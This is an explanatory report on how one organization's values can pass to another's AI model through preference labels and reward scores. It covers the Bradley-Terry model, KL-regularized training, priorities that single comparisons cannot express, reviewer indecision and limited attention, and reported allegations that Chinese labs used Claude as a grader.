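# What survives when organizations share values only through preferences and reward scores

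## How organizations pass on values through comparisons and scores

An organization that wants another organization's AI model to share its values can record which of two outputs it prefers, or give each output a score. The other organization then trains a model to produce more of what the first one favored. The first organization does not have to hand over its own model or the data behind it. Language model developers routinely use this method in-house, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers judge a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the answers they liked. In this report, the sender is the organization passing on its values, and the receiver is the one training a model on the sender's judgments. "Values" means how the sender wants a model to behave, including how much more it wants one thing than another. A comparison or a score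 conveys only a small part of this, so the receiver has to fill in the rest.

### Claude as a grader for DeepSeek

An organization's values can be passed on this way without its agreement. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the language model Claude, accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of using Claude through fraudulent accounts to improve its own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some of the requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A reward model is trained to score answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts another model so that its answers score higher.

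A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should satisfy. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model in training writes an answer and a second language model checks it against the rubric, producing a single number. One criterion in a medical rubric from the paper is that the answer considers tuberculosis. Every answer written during training needs its own call to the grader, which gets expensive. A lab that uses someone else's model as the grader therefore has to send it many requests.

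All of this is Anthropic's account, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to DeepSeek based on synchronized traffic, shared payment methods and account metadata that it traced to specific researchers. Outsiders cannot easily check any of this evidence. The size of the grading operation is also unclear. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, but that figure includes general reasoning tasks and requests for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic gave no separate count for grading. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the extent of DeepSeek's use "actually quite small". That seems right if the aim was to copy Claude's text, but it is less obvious for grading, since developers have trained useful reward models on datasets of roughly that size.

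In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting the capabilities of US models on an industrial scale. In September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A ministry spokesperson described distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a neutral technique that US companies also use. The ministry was responding to the agencies' broader charge, not to Anthropic's February claim about grading.

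By then Anthropic had made similar claims about other labs. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the Chinese lab Zhipu had Claude judge model outputs and score training data, and that Xiaomi had it judge the quality of certain answers. In one of the Zhipu campaigns it describes, the lab took example solutions to hacking challenges from a different US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

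How much of Anthropic's values could have reached DeepSeek this way depends a lot on who wrote the rubrics, which Anthropic did not report. If DeepSeek wrote them, it had already decided what counts as a good answer, and Claude only judged whether each answer met the criteria. A grader has plenty of room to apply its own values to a criterion such as "gives safe advice", because it has to decide what is safe, but almost none with "considers tuberculosis".

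### Sharing by agreement

Organizations also pass on judgments willingly. The simplest way is to publish a preference dataset, a file of prompts with two responses each and a mark on the preferred one. In 2022 Anthropic published its crowdworkers' comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and anyone can train a reward model on them. Organizations that will not publish their judgments can use federated preference learning. Each participant keeps its reviewers' judgments on its own machines, trains a copy of a shared model on them, and sends only the resulting model changes to a coordinator, which averages them with the other participants' changes.

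Organizations hold back their training data and model weights mostly for practical reasons. Training data often contains other people's confidential information. According to Anthropic, the user conversations that Xiaomi allegedly fed to Claude contained names, contact information and corporate data from hundreds of people. Losing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is worse because whoever holds them can run the model without paying and train its safeguards away. The weights are also the product of most of what the developer spent on training. A list of preferences reveals much less, so it is safer to share but describes what the sender wants less completely.

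### From the sender's values to the receiver's model

Suppose a lab that knows a lot about medical advice wants other developers' models to give the kind of advice it approves of. A user who has had a headache for four days asks whether they can keep taking ibuprofen. The lab's reviewers look at three answers. The brief one gives only the maximum daily dose. The cautious one declines to discuss doses and tells the user to see a doctor. The thorough one gives the dose, lists the warning signs that would make a headache urgent, and says when to see a doctor.

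The reviewers bring the sender's values to this task: views about safety, usefulness and the reader's time, some held more strongly than others. Before any of these can reach the receiver, somebody has to choose the prompts and the answers to compare. If nobody includes a cautious answer, the reviewers never get to judge caution. The receiver may make these choices itself, as DeepSeek allegedly did when it decided what to send to Claude.

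Reviewers reply with either preference labels or reward scores. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a reviewer preferred, such as a thorough answer over a cautious one. A reward score is a single number for one response, such as 7 out of 10 for the thorough answer. With labels, the receiver usually trains a reward model to predict them. With scores, it can train a reward model on the numbers or use the grader itself as the reward model. The receiver then trains a base model, which already has its own tendencies, to produce responses that earn high reward. The result is a new policy, which is the trained model's probability of giving each possible response.

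The reward model has to extrapolate a great deal from limited data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this process in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They point out that a learned preference model must extend from the responses reviewers saw to responses they never saw, from a curated set of prompts to whatever users type, and from the sampled reviewers to a wider population. The lab's judgments about headaches may therefore govern answers about chest pain or even tax.

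### Turning labels into rewards

To get from labels to numbers, the receiver needs an assumption about how reviewers choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and assumes that a reviewer prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

The log odds of preferring one response over another equal the difference between their rewards. Suppose the thorough answer has reward 2, the cautious answer 1 and the brief answer 0. The thorough and cautious answers differ by 1, so reviewers should pick the thorough answer with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The thorough and brief answers differ by 2, which gives about 88%. Equal rewards give 50%.

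The receiver works in the other direction, from the labels to the rewards. For each label, training adds a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one. If the reward model scores the thorough answer 1 point higher, the penalty is about 0.31 for each reviewer who preferred that answer and about 1.31 for each who preferred the other. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total penalty. If this pair is the only data and 73% of reviewers prefer the thorough answer, the total is smallest when the predicted probability is also 73%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.

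The receiver infers the reward gap between two responses from how often reviewers disagree, since no reviewer states it directly. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single underlying reward for each response, and the exact size of the gap depends on the shape the receiver assumes for that noise. Under Bradley-Terry, a 99% preference implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% preference does. If the receiver assumed the noise followed a bell curve instead, the same labels would imply a ratio of about 3.8.

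### Turning rewards into behavior

A receiver that simply maximized reward would push its model toward whatever the reward model happens to rate highest, including strange text that no reviewer ever judged. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, for a single prompt, the receiver looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

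$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved: the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of new probability divided by base probability. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and movement. A large $\beta$ makes movement cheap. (Many papers put $\beta$ in front of the penalty, so that their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.)

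The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Each response's new probability, $\pi^*(y)$, is proportional to its base probability times the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward. Dividing by $Z$, the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)e^{\beta r(y)}$ over all responses, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

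Suppose the receiver's base model gives the brief answer half the time, the cautious answer 30% of the time and the thorough answer 20% of the time. With the rewards from before, training would produce these probabilities:

| Answer | Reward | Base model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 50% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Cautious | 1 | 30% | 29% | 7% |
| Thorough | 2 | 20% | 53% | 93% |

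The same preferences from the same sender can give a model that is thorough about half the time or nearly always, depending on the $\beta$ the receiver chose. A high $\beta$ also magnifies small errors. At $\beta = 10$, a mistake of 0.2 in the gap between two rewards changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of more than seven. Because each response's weight is multiplied by its probability under the base model, two receivers with different base models will end up with different policies even if they agree on $\beta$ and every reward.

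It is fair to ask why the receiver should use this objective at all. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that it has no known justification from learning theory. As labels accumulate, the receiver should rely more on them and less on the base model, so the penalty ought to shrink toward zero. But with no penalty the best policy gives the top-scoring answer every time, which is a poor way for a language model to behave, and with a lasting penalty the base model keeps holding back what the labels could teach. The paper proposes a different reading of the labels. Assume that there is an ideal target model, and that reviewers prefer a response more often when the target model is more likely to give it:

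$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\pi^*(a)^\gamma}{\pi^*(a)^\gamma + \pi^*(b)^\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the target model, which the receiver tries to recover from the labels. With $\gamma = 1$, the preferences in the example imply a target that gives the brief answer 9% of the time, the cautious answer 24% and the thorough answer 67%, whatever the base model did. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the thorough answer rises to about 87%.

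In theory, that removes the awkward role of the base model, but the receiver still has to choose $\gamma$. The reviewers' labels cannot show which value is right, because they record only which answer the reviewers preferred, not how often a model should give the second-best one.

### What counts as loss

Information about values is lost when two different sets of values produce the same signal. For a fixed set of questions, let $S(v)$ be the labels or scores that a sender with values $v$ would give, including how often each label would occur. If $v$ and $v'$ differ but $S(v) = S(v')$, the receiver cannot tell from the signal which of them the sender holds, however many labels it collects. Having too few labels is a different problem, which more reviewers would fix. For example, a hundred reviewers might split 68 to 32 where a million would split 73% to 27%.

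Suppose one lab dislikes the brief answer to the headache question because it leaves out the warning signs, and another dislikes it because it sounds curt. Both prefer the thorough answer equally often, so their labels match. Then a user asks how to spell "acetaminophen". The first lab would be happy with a one-word answer and the second would not, but a receiver that knows only the headache labels can't tell which lab it is working for. Comparing a curt answer to the spelling question with a friendly one would distinguish the labs. The information lost here depends on which questions the comparisons cover, though some differences in values stay hidden even when the receiver can ask for unlimited comparisons.

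Some loss is harmless. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any Bradley-Terry probability, so no one can detect it from the labels. It doesn't change the trained policy either, because the extra factor cancels when the policy's probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Loss matters when it hides a difference between values that call for different behavior, like those of the two labs on the spelling question.

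Values are lost when a change in what the sender wants doesn't change the signal. Majority voting loses the size of the majority in this way. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before they train the reward model. A split of 73 to 27 then looks the same as a split of 99 to 1.

Values are distorted when the receiver takes the signal as evidence that the sender wants something it does not want, or wants it in a different way than it does. For example, 73% of one lab's reviewers might always choose the thorough answer over the cautious one, while the other 27% always choose the cautious one. At a second lab, every reviewer might lean slightly toward the thorough answer and pick it 73% of the time. If the labels don't identify the reviewers, the two labs look the same, so the split at the first lab is erased. A receiver that applies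 the usual Bradley-Terry reading will then conclude that both labs have a mild, shared preference, which is wrong for the first lab because no reviewer there has a mild preference.

Content is added when some of the finished model's behavior comes from a source other than the sender. Examples include the base model's tone and the reward model's extrapolation to kinds of questions the reviewers never saw. An outside grader can also add its own views wherever a rubric leaves room for judgment. Additions are not always bad (a good base model may handle the tax question well), but the receiver should not mistake them for the sender's wishes.

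The distinction matters mostly for deciding what to do next. If the size of the majority has been lost, the receiver needs more information from the sender, such as the vote counts. If the receiver has mistaken disagreement for noise but still knows which reviewer gave each label, it may be able to fix the error with the labels it already has. Added content is harder to spot because the signal contains nothing to compare it with, so someone has to ask the sender to check the finished model's answers.

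## Values that a single comparison cannot express

The receiver may never learn some of what the sender wants, even if the sender is a single person who answers every question sincerely and the receiver can ask about as many prompts as it likes. Each comparison covers one prompt, but some values, such as fairness, concern how a model treats several prompts taken together.

### Treating two groups alike

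One prompt asks for jokes about French people and another asks for jokes about Germans. The sender cares only that a model applies the same standard to both groups, so it would accept a model that writes both sets of jokes or declines both, but not a model that writes only one.

Now the receiver asks about the French prompt alone. Writing the jokes is better if the model also writes the German ones, and otherwise declining is better. The question leaves out the German prompt, so the sender has no reason to prefer either answer and, if it has to give one, might as well choose at random. The same happens when the receiver asks about the German prompt alone, so over many repetitions the labels for both prompts approach a 50–50 split. Under the Bradley-Terry model, writing and declining then have equal rewards.

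| French jokes | German jokes | Value to the sender | Reward the receiver infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | Writes | 1 | 0 |
| Declines | Declines | 1 | 0 |
| Writes | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Declines | Writes | 0 | 0 |

The receiver cannot rule out the two unequal policies. Because the rewards are equal, training leaves the base model's behavior unchanged. If the base model fulfills 90% of requests for French jokes and 30% of requests for German jokes, the finished model will too. Given one request of each kind, it will write one joke but not the other about two times in three.

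Scores have the same problem if each one covers a single prompt. Whatever four scores the sender gives, the two equal policies have the same combined total as the two unequal ones, because each combined total contains every score once. So the equal policies cannot both beat the unequal ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove this for a matching example with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what the model did before. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason that if two policies are both optimal under such a reward, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. A Markov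 reward therefore can't express a task as simple as "always go in the same direction".

The receiver could settle the matter by instead asking the sender to compare a model that writes both sets of jokes with one that writes only the French ones.

### Why some priorities disappear

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives a general account of this kind of loss. In its model, a person has several priorities, each weighted by how much it matters to them. Each priority ranks whole policies, where a policy here means one fixed response to each prompt.

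Suppose a comparison asks about responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. The person can imagine some policy $F$, change only its response to $x$, and work out how much priority $j$ gains from $y$ rather than $y'$:

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'}).$$

Here $u_j$ is the utility of a policy according to priority $j$, and $F_{x \to y}$ is the policy $F$ with its response to $x$ set to $y$. A priority is perfectly separable if this gain is the same for every $F$. Good spelling is perfectly separable if correcting a typo in one answer is worth the same however the model spells elsewhere. A priority is inseparable if the gain is positive for some policies and negative for others. In the extreme case, which Flanigan and Si call perfectly inseparable, the gain is $+\delta$ for exactly half the policies and $-\delta$ for the other half. Equal treatment of the two joke prompts is perfectly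 inseparable, with $\delta = 1$. Proportional shares and concern for whoever is worst off can be too.

The comparison doesn't specify $F$, so the person has to reduce all these gains to one number. Flanigan and Si allow almost any way of doing that, including the average or the maximum, as long as it treats every $F$ alike and returns the common value when all the gains are equal. With a perfectly inseparable priority, choosing $y$ over $y'$ gives the same collection of gains as choosing $y'$ over $y$, so both responses get equal support and the priority cancels out.

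A sender with perfectly inseparable priorities gives the same labels as a sender without them, except for the amount of noise, so a receiver that doesn't know how much noise to expect can't tell the two apart. If the remaining priorities are perfectly separable, a receiver using Bradley-Terry can fit the labels exactly and see no sign that anything is missing. Even a receiver that knows the sender might care about equal treatment can't tell how much, because the labels are consistent with any weight on it from zero up to, but not including, one.

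A single comparison can miss the priority that matters most. In an example adapted from the paper, a sender has two gifts to divide between a relative and a stranger. It puts 90% of its weight on leaving nobody out and 10% on favoring the relative. Giving both gifts to the stranger scores 0, giving both to the relative scores 0.10, and splitting them scores 0.95. When the receiver asks about one gift at a time, the concern for fairness cancels out and only the favoritism is left, so the receiver concludes that the relative should get both.

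Priorities that cancel only partly can mislead the receiver instead. Suppose the sender's only priority is that the relative get 55% of the gifts and the stranger 45%. With two gifts, an even split comes closest. But in Flanigan and Si's model, giving one gift to the relative gains 0.6 if the stranger gets the other, and loses 0.4 if the relative gets both. A sender who averages the gain and the loss favors the relative for each gift, so the receiver again gives the relative everything.

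The exact cancellation depends on the reviewer weighting every possible background policy equally, which real reviewers probably don't do. They have some idea of how the model behaves, so their labels contain some information about fairness, but that information can be misleading. Suppose the current model writes German jokes and declines French ones. A reviewer who knows this should prefer writing the jokes for the French prompt and declining for the German prompt, because each choice would match how the model treats the other language. A receiver that trains on both labels gets a model that writes French jokes and declines German ones, which is just as unfair.

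The proof also assumes that people combine their priorities by something like a weighted sum, that noise follows a regular pattern, and that people can always decide. Flanigan and Si had small, high-stakes decisions in mind, such as who should receive a kidney, but they argue that the results also apply to language models because the argument concerns what comparisons can reveal, not how hard the model is to train. Their argument seems right for a stated wish like equal treatment, but it is an open question how many of a typical reviewer's values work this way.

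### When the sender cannot decide

Bradley-Terry is the special case of this model in which every priority is perfectly separable and people can always decide. The second condition often fails too, for two different reasons, which Flanigan and Si illustrate with a runaway trolley. If the trolley will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, there are strong reasons on both sides. If it will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, there are hardly any reasons on either side.

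Their model keeps the support for each option separate. Conflict might mean support of 0.45 for each option, and indifference 0.01 for each. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, which is zero in both cases. If the sender has to pick left or right, both cases can produce 50–50 labels and equal rewards. Yet the sender may well want a model to slow down and consult the user when there is conflict, and to proceed when there is indifference.

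A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan et al., 2020) describes a choice between two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. If 95% of forced answers favored the lighter drinker, the Bradley-Terry reward gap would be about 2.9, larger than the gap between the thorough and brief headache answers, and a receiver would conclude that one drink a week matters a great deal.

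To compare the two formats, the same researchers gave 15 choices between kidney patients to 62 people who could answer "flip a coin" and to 60 others who had to pick a patient.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

People chose to flip a coin for about 30% of their answers. Leaving those answers out gives the more popular patient 89% of the votes, and splitting them evenly gives 77%. The group that had to choose gave that patient 83%, a statistically significant difference from both figures. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. So undecided people often lean one way, but a receiver with only forced choices can't distinguish those leanings from firm preferences.

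In a second study, 106 of 132 participants chose to flip a coin at least once over 40 choices between patients. No single explanation fitted everyone. Some seemed to flip when the patients were nearly equal, others when both had a strong claim. This is decent evidence that people can report indecision, but a receiving organization should be careful in interpreting such reports.

Flanigan and Si add evidence from 20 interviews in which people each talked through three kidney choices. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed some sign of indecision, and eight did so on at least two choices. The signs included phrases like "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they have made up their minds, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the coin flips.

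### What reports of indecision are worth

To measure how much forced choice harms learning, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates who differed on five features. An algorithm estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, assuming that their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. When the simulated people were undecided, they chose in one of three ways. The table shows how much worse the algorithm's choices were than the best available, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

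| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favored the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, even though the errors in the estimated weights were between 14% and 24% of the maximum. The algorithm usually made good choices despite its inaccurate estimates of what people cared about. That may be good enough for routine decisions, but the worst cases are much more worrying.

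The researchers then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. In a setting with moderate indecision, an algorithm that used these reports got the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014. Forced choices left an error of 0.16, even when people resolved their indecision exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Discarding the undecided answers left an error of 0.34.

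Reports of indecision help because they narrow down the weights from both sides. If someone prefers the younger patient to the one with children, age could matter slightly more to them or vastly more, but if they are torn, the two considerations must be close to balanced. Asking undecided people whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference to how fast the algorithm learned. A receiver might still want to know, since conflict and indifference call for different behavior.

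These gains would probably be smaller in practice. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, whereas real reviewers might press "can't decide" to save effort. The algorithm also picked its questions to be as informative as possible. Idealized forced choice did better when people were undecided about nearly everything.

Developers who do collect ties often discard them. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a filtered version of MultiPref, a public set of human comparisons, in which 26% of the judgments were ties, and excluded those ties from both training and testing. Suppose 60 reviewers call two answers equal, 30 prefer the first and 10 prefer the second. Without the ties, the first answer wins 75% of the time, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.1. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives 60% and a gap of 0.4. Neither method is clearly right,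 given what McElfresh and colleagues found about coin flips, but discarding the ties makes a mostly indifferent group appear to have a fairly clear preference.

Some reviewers have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent reviewers from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because inconsistent reviewers may also hold different values from the rest.

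Using a language model as the reviewer is unlikely to solve this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that language models rarely expressed indecision in kidney choices like the ones above, even when they could choose a coin flip. Further training on a small number of examples often brought their answers closer to people's. A sender that uses a model to grade should check whether it expresses indecision, or the receiver may get firm answers to questions that the sender's own staff would find hard.

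### The same verdict for different reasons

Even a firm verdict leaves out the reasons for it. An organization's verdict may not follow from the views most of its members hold. Suppose three reviewers at a medical lab must decide whether a model should give a certain answer about drug doses or decline. They agree that the model should give the answer only if it is both accurate and safe.

| Reviewer | Accurate? | Safe? | Give the answer? |
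|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but most think the answer is accurate, most think it is safe, and most vote against giving it. This is the discursive dilemma. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) traces the idea to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who called their version the doctrinal paradox, and to the philosopher Philip Pettit. If the lab votes on the verdict, the label favors declining. If it votes on accuracy and safety separately and derives the verdict from those votes, the label favors answering. The receiver sees only the label, so it can't tell which procedure the lab used.

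A different voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure can always turn members' judgments into a complete and consistent set if it accepts any consistent views, counts every member equally and treats every question the same way. An organization has to give up one of these requirements, for example by letting the votes on reasons determine the verdict.

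The missing reasons matter once the receiver meets a new case, as with the two labs that disliked the brief headache answer for different reasons. If someone adds a citation that settles all doubts about accuracy, Carla changes sides and the answer wins two to one. If Carla had shared Ben's view that the answer was accurate but unsafe, the first vote would have been the same, but the citation would not change her vote.

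The receiver could learn this by asking about the improved answer, but only if it first guesses that accuracy might be the issue. With a one-line explanation from each reviewer, it would have known what to ask about.

### What people can judge but not write down

Supporters of comparisons can fairly reply that people often know what they want only when they see it. An editor can pick the better of two paragraphs without being able to state a rule for the choice. Assigning numbers is also hard. Abel and colleagues repeat an earlier remark that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall" is challenging, and describe how such difficulties led researchers to infer rewards from behavior and comparisons. The reasons people give when asked may also be unreliable. Flanigan and Si discuss psychological research suggesting that people often make moral judgments by quick intuition and supply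 the reasons afterward.

This reply is convincing for qualities that a reviewer can find in the response itself, such as clarity, tact or whether an explanation makes sense to a beginner. Written instructions about these tend to be vague, and a few thousand comparisons may well do better. The reply is much less convincing for equal treatment or fair shares, because a reviewer with good intuition about one joke still cannot tell from it whether the model treats another group the same way. Many of these values are easy to put into words, such as "Treat the two groups alike", which the receiver could not have learned from any number of labels on single prompts.

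Some awkward cases fall in between. A reviewer may feel that a model's stories have become repetitive without being able to say what repeats. A single story won't show the problem, and a written rule may miss it. Here it makes sense to keep using comparisons but change what reviewers compare, for instance by having them choose between two sets of ten stories.

Flanigan and Si propose asking for priorities directly. The sender first describes in its own words how the model should and should not behave. The sender then answers comparisons and explains its choices, which may bring up priorities it forgot to mention. The receiver turns each priority into a utility function and uses the comparisons to estimate their weights. Because the sender named the priorities, it can review the result and correct it.

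This would help most with priorities that cancel only partly. A receiver that knows the sender wants a 55–45 split can recognize that a slight lean toward the relative reflects that split. Naming the priorities is not enough when they are perfectly inseparable, because single-prompt comparisons still contain no information about their weights. The receiver would have to ask the sender how much they matter, or have it compare behavior across several prompts at once.

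Turning words into utility functions is also hard because the same words can have several readings. "Treat the two groups alike" could mean giving matching answers to matching prompts, or declining equally often overall. A model that declines half of each group's requests, but a different half for each, satisfies only the second reading. Flanigan and Si suggest that the receiver keep several readings and ask the sender when the choice between them would change what the model does.

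## How much one comparison reveals

Comparisons can convey some values well, but each preference label carries at most one bit of information because it has only two possible values. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, a message picked from $N$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 N$ bits.

| Message | Possible messages | Size |
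|---|---|---|
| One preference label | 2 | 1 bit |
| A ranking of ten responses | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |
| Ten scores with 256 levels each | 256¹⁰ | 80 bits |

A sender needs at least 22 labels to convey a ranking of ten responses, even if its reviewers never make a mistake. Comparing all 45 pairs would take 45 labels, more than half of them redundant because many results follow from others. A dataset of 150,000 labels holds at most 19 kilobytes of information, less than a typical photo. It can still train a useful reward model, but only because the receiver's model has already learned a great deal.

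### Unpredictable labels can be empty

These sizes are upper limits. What a label actually carries depends first on how predictable it is. If the receiver expects one response to win with probability $p$, the label's entropy, or average unpredictability, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A comparison label has 1 bit of entropy when the reviewer has a 50% chance of preferring one response, 0.84 bits when the chance is 73%, and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. But a reviewer who tosses a coin also produces labels with 1 bit of entropy each, and those labels carry no information about the responses.

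Mutual information leaves out that kind of randomness. It is the label's entropy minus the entropy that would remain if the receiver knew the sender's values. Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to value the thorough headache answer 1 point more or 1 point less than the cautious one. Both labels are then equally likely, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. A receiver that knew the sender's values could predict the label 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of entropy. The label therefore carries 0.16 bits about the sender's values. If the reviewer tossed a coin, knowing the values wouldn't help predict the label, so the mutual information would be zero.

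Real preference labels carry well under one bit of information. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. If one report in each pair was actually better and the experts made independent errors at the same rate, each expert would be right about 83% of the time, and one label would carry about a third of a bit. This estimate is rough because some of the disagreement was probably about taste. The experts agreed more about law than about the arts.

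Asking for more detail doesn't always help either. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports simulations in which a simple counting method recovered the true ranking faster from win-or-lose labels than from graded ones that also recorded how decisive each win was. Discarding the grades cannot add information, so the counting method must have used the noisy grades badly. A receiver with a better method might have learned more from them.

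### Close pairs and hidden differences

So far the reviewer's errors have been plain noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that they have more structure, because reviewers have limited time and check some things more readily than others. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing the first response over the second are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = c + b\,d.$$

The value gap $d$ is how much more the sender would value the first response than the second after studying both carefully. Attention $b$, which is never negative, measures how strongly that gap affects the reviewer's choice. The default $c$ is a pull toward one response for reasons unrelated to the gap, such as its place on the screen. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where $c = 0$ and $b = 1$. Any other attention level would be harmless if it were the same for every pair, since it would only rescale the rewards.

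The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of working out which choice is better. If each unit of information takes effort $\kappa$, the best strategy gives log odds equal to the gap divided by $\kappa$, plus a habit term. Attention is then $1/\kappa$, so doubling the effort of checking halves the effect of the gap. The strategy has the same form as the trained policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the reviewer's habits in place of the base model. For ordinary labels, Xing uses the formula as a simplified description rather than deriving it from this theory.

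Two pairs of answers about ibuprofen can be equally hard for reviewers to judge for different reasons. In the first pair, both answers are correct and one is slightly better worded, a gap of 0.2 that any reviewer can see, so attention is 1. In the second, the answers read equally well, but one gives a daily limit three times too high. A pharmacist would put that gap at 4, but a hurried reviewer doesn't look up the dose, so attention is only 0.05. Multiplying the gap by attention gives log odds of 0.2 for both pairs, so reviewers choose the better answer 55% of the time in each, even though the answers are close in quality only in the first.

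A receiver using Bradley-Terry infers a gap of 0.2 both times. That is fine for the wording, but for the dose, training with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of the safe answer over the dangerous one by about 1.2, when the sender's actual values imply a factor of 55. A "can't decide" button wouldn't fix this, because a reviewer who missed the error may be sure that the answers are equally good.

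*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that reviewers miss things. In the study, 300 people compared responses from the helpfulness data that Anthropic published in 2022. The text was blurry until a participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could track what each person read. People mostly skipped words near the ends of responses, and they skipped more of the response they rejected (22 words on average) than of the one they chose (16). They could easily miss an error in the last sentence. The blurred text slowed people down, though, so they may have skipped more than they normally would. People who agreed with each other had read no more of the text than people who disagreed.

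### Why more labels do not separate the explanations

Suppose reviewers choose one response 55% of the time, and the receiver has so many labels that it knows this figure exactly. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value gap $d$ | Attention $b$ | Default $c$ | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, easy to see | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Much better, hard to see | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
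| Worse, but with a more appealing format | −1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Xing proves that this happens with any set of comparisons. For any rewards and any levels of attention, the model reproduces every label frequency exactly if the default for each pair is set to $c = \log\frac{P}{1-P} - bd$. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't rule out any of these explanations. Without defaults, a majority shows which response is better, but the gap can still be any size. And if attention varies from pair to pair, fitting a single set of rewards can put responses in the wrong order even when every majority is right.

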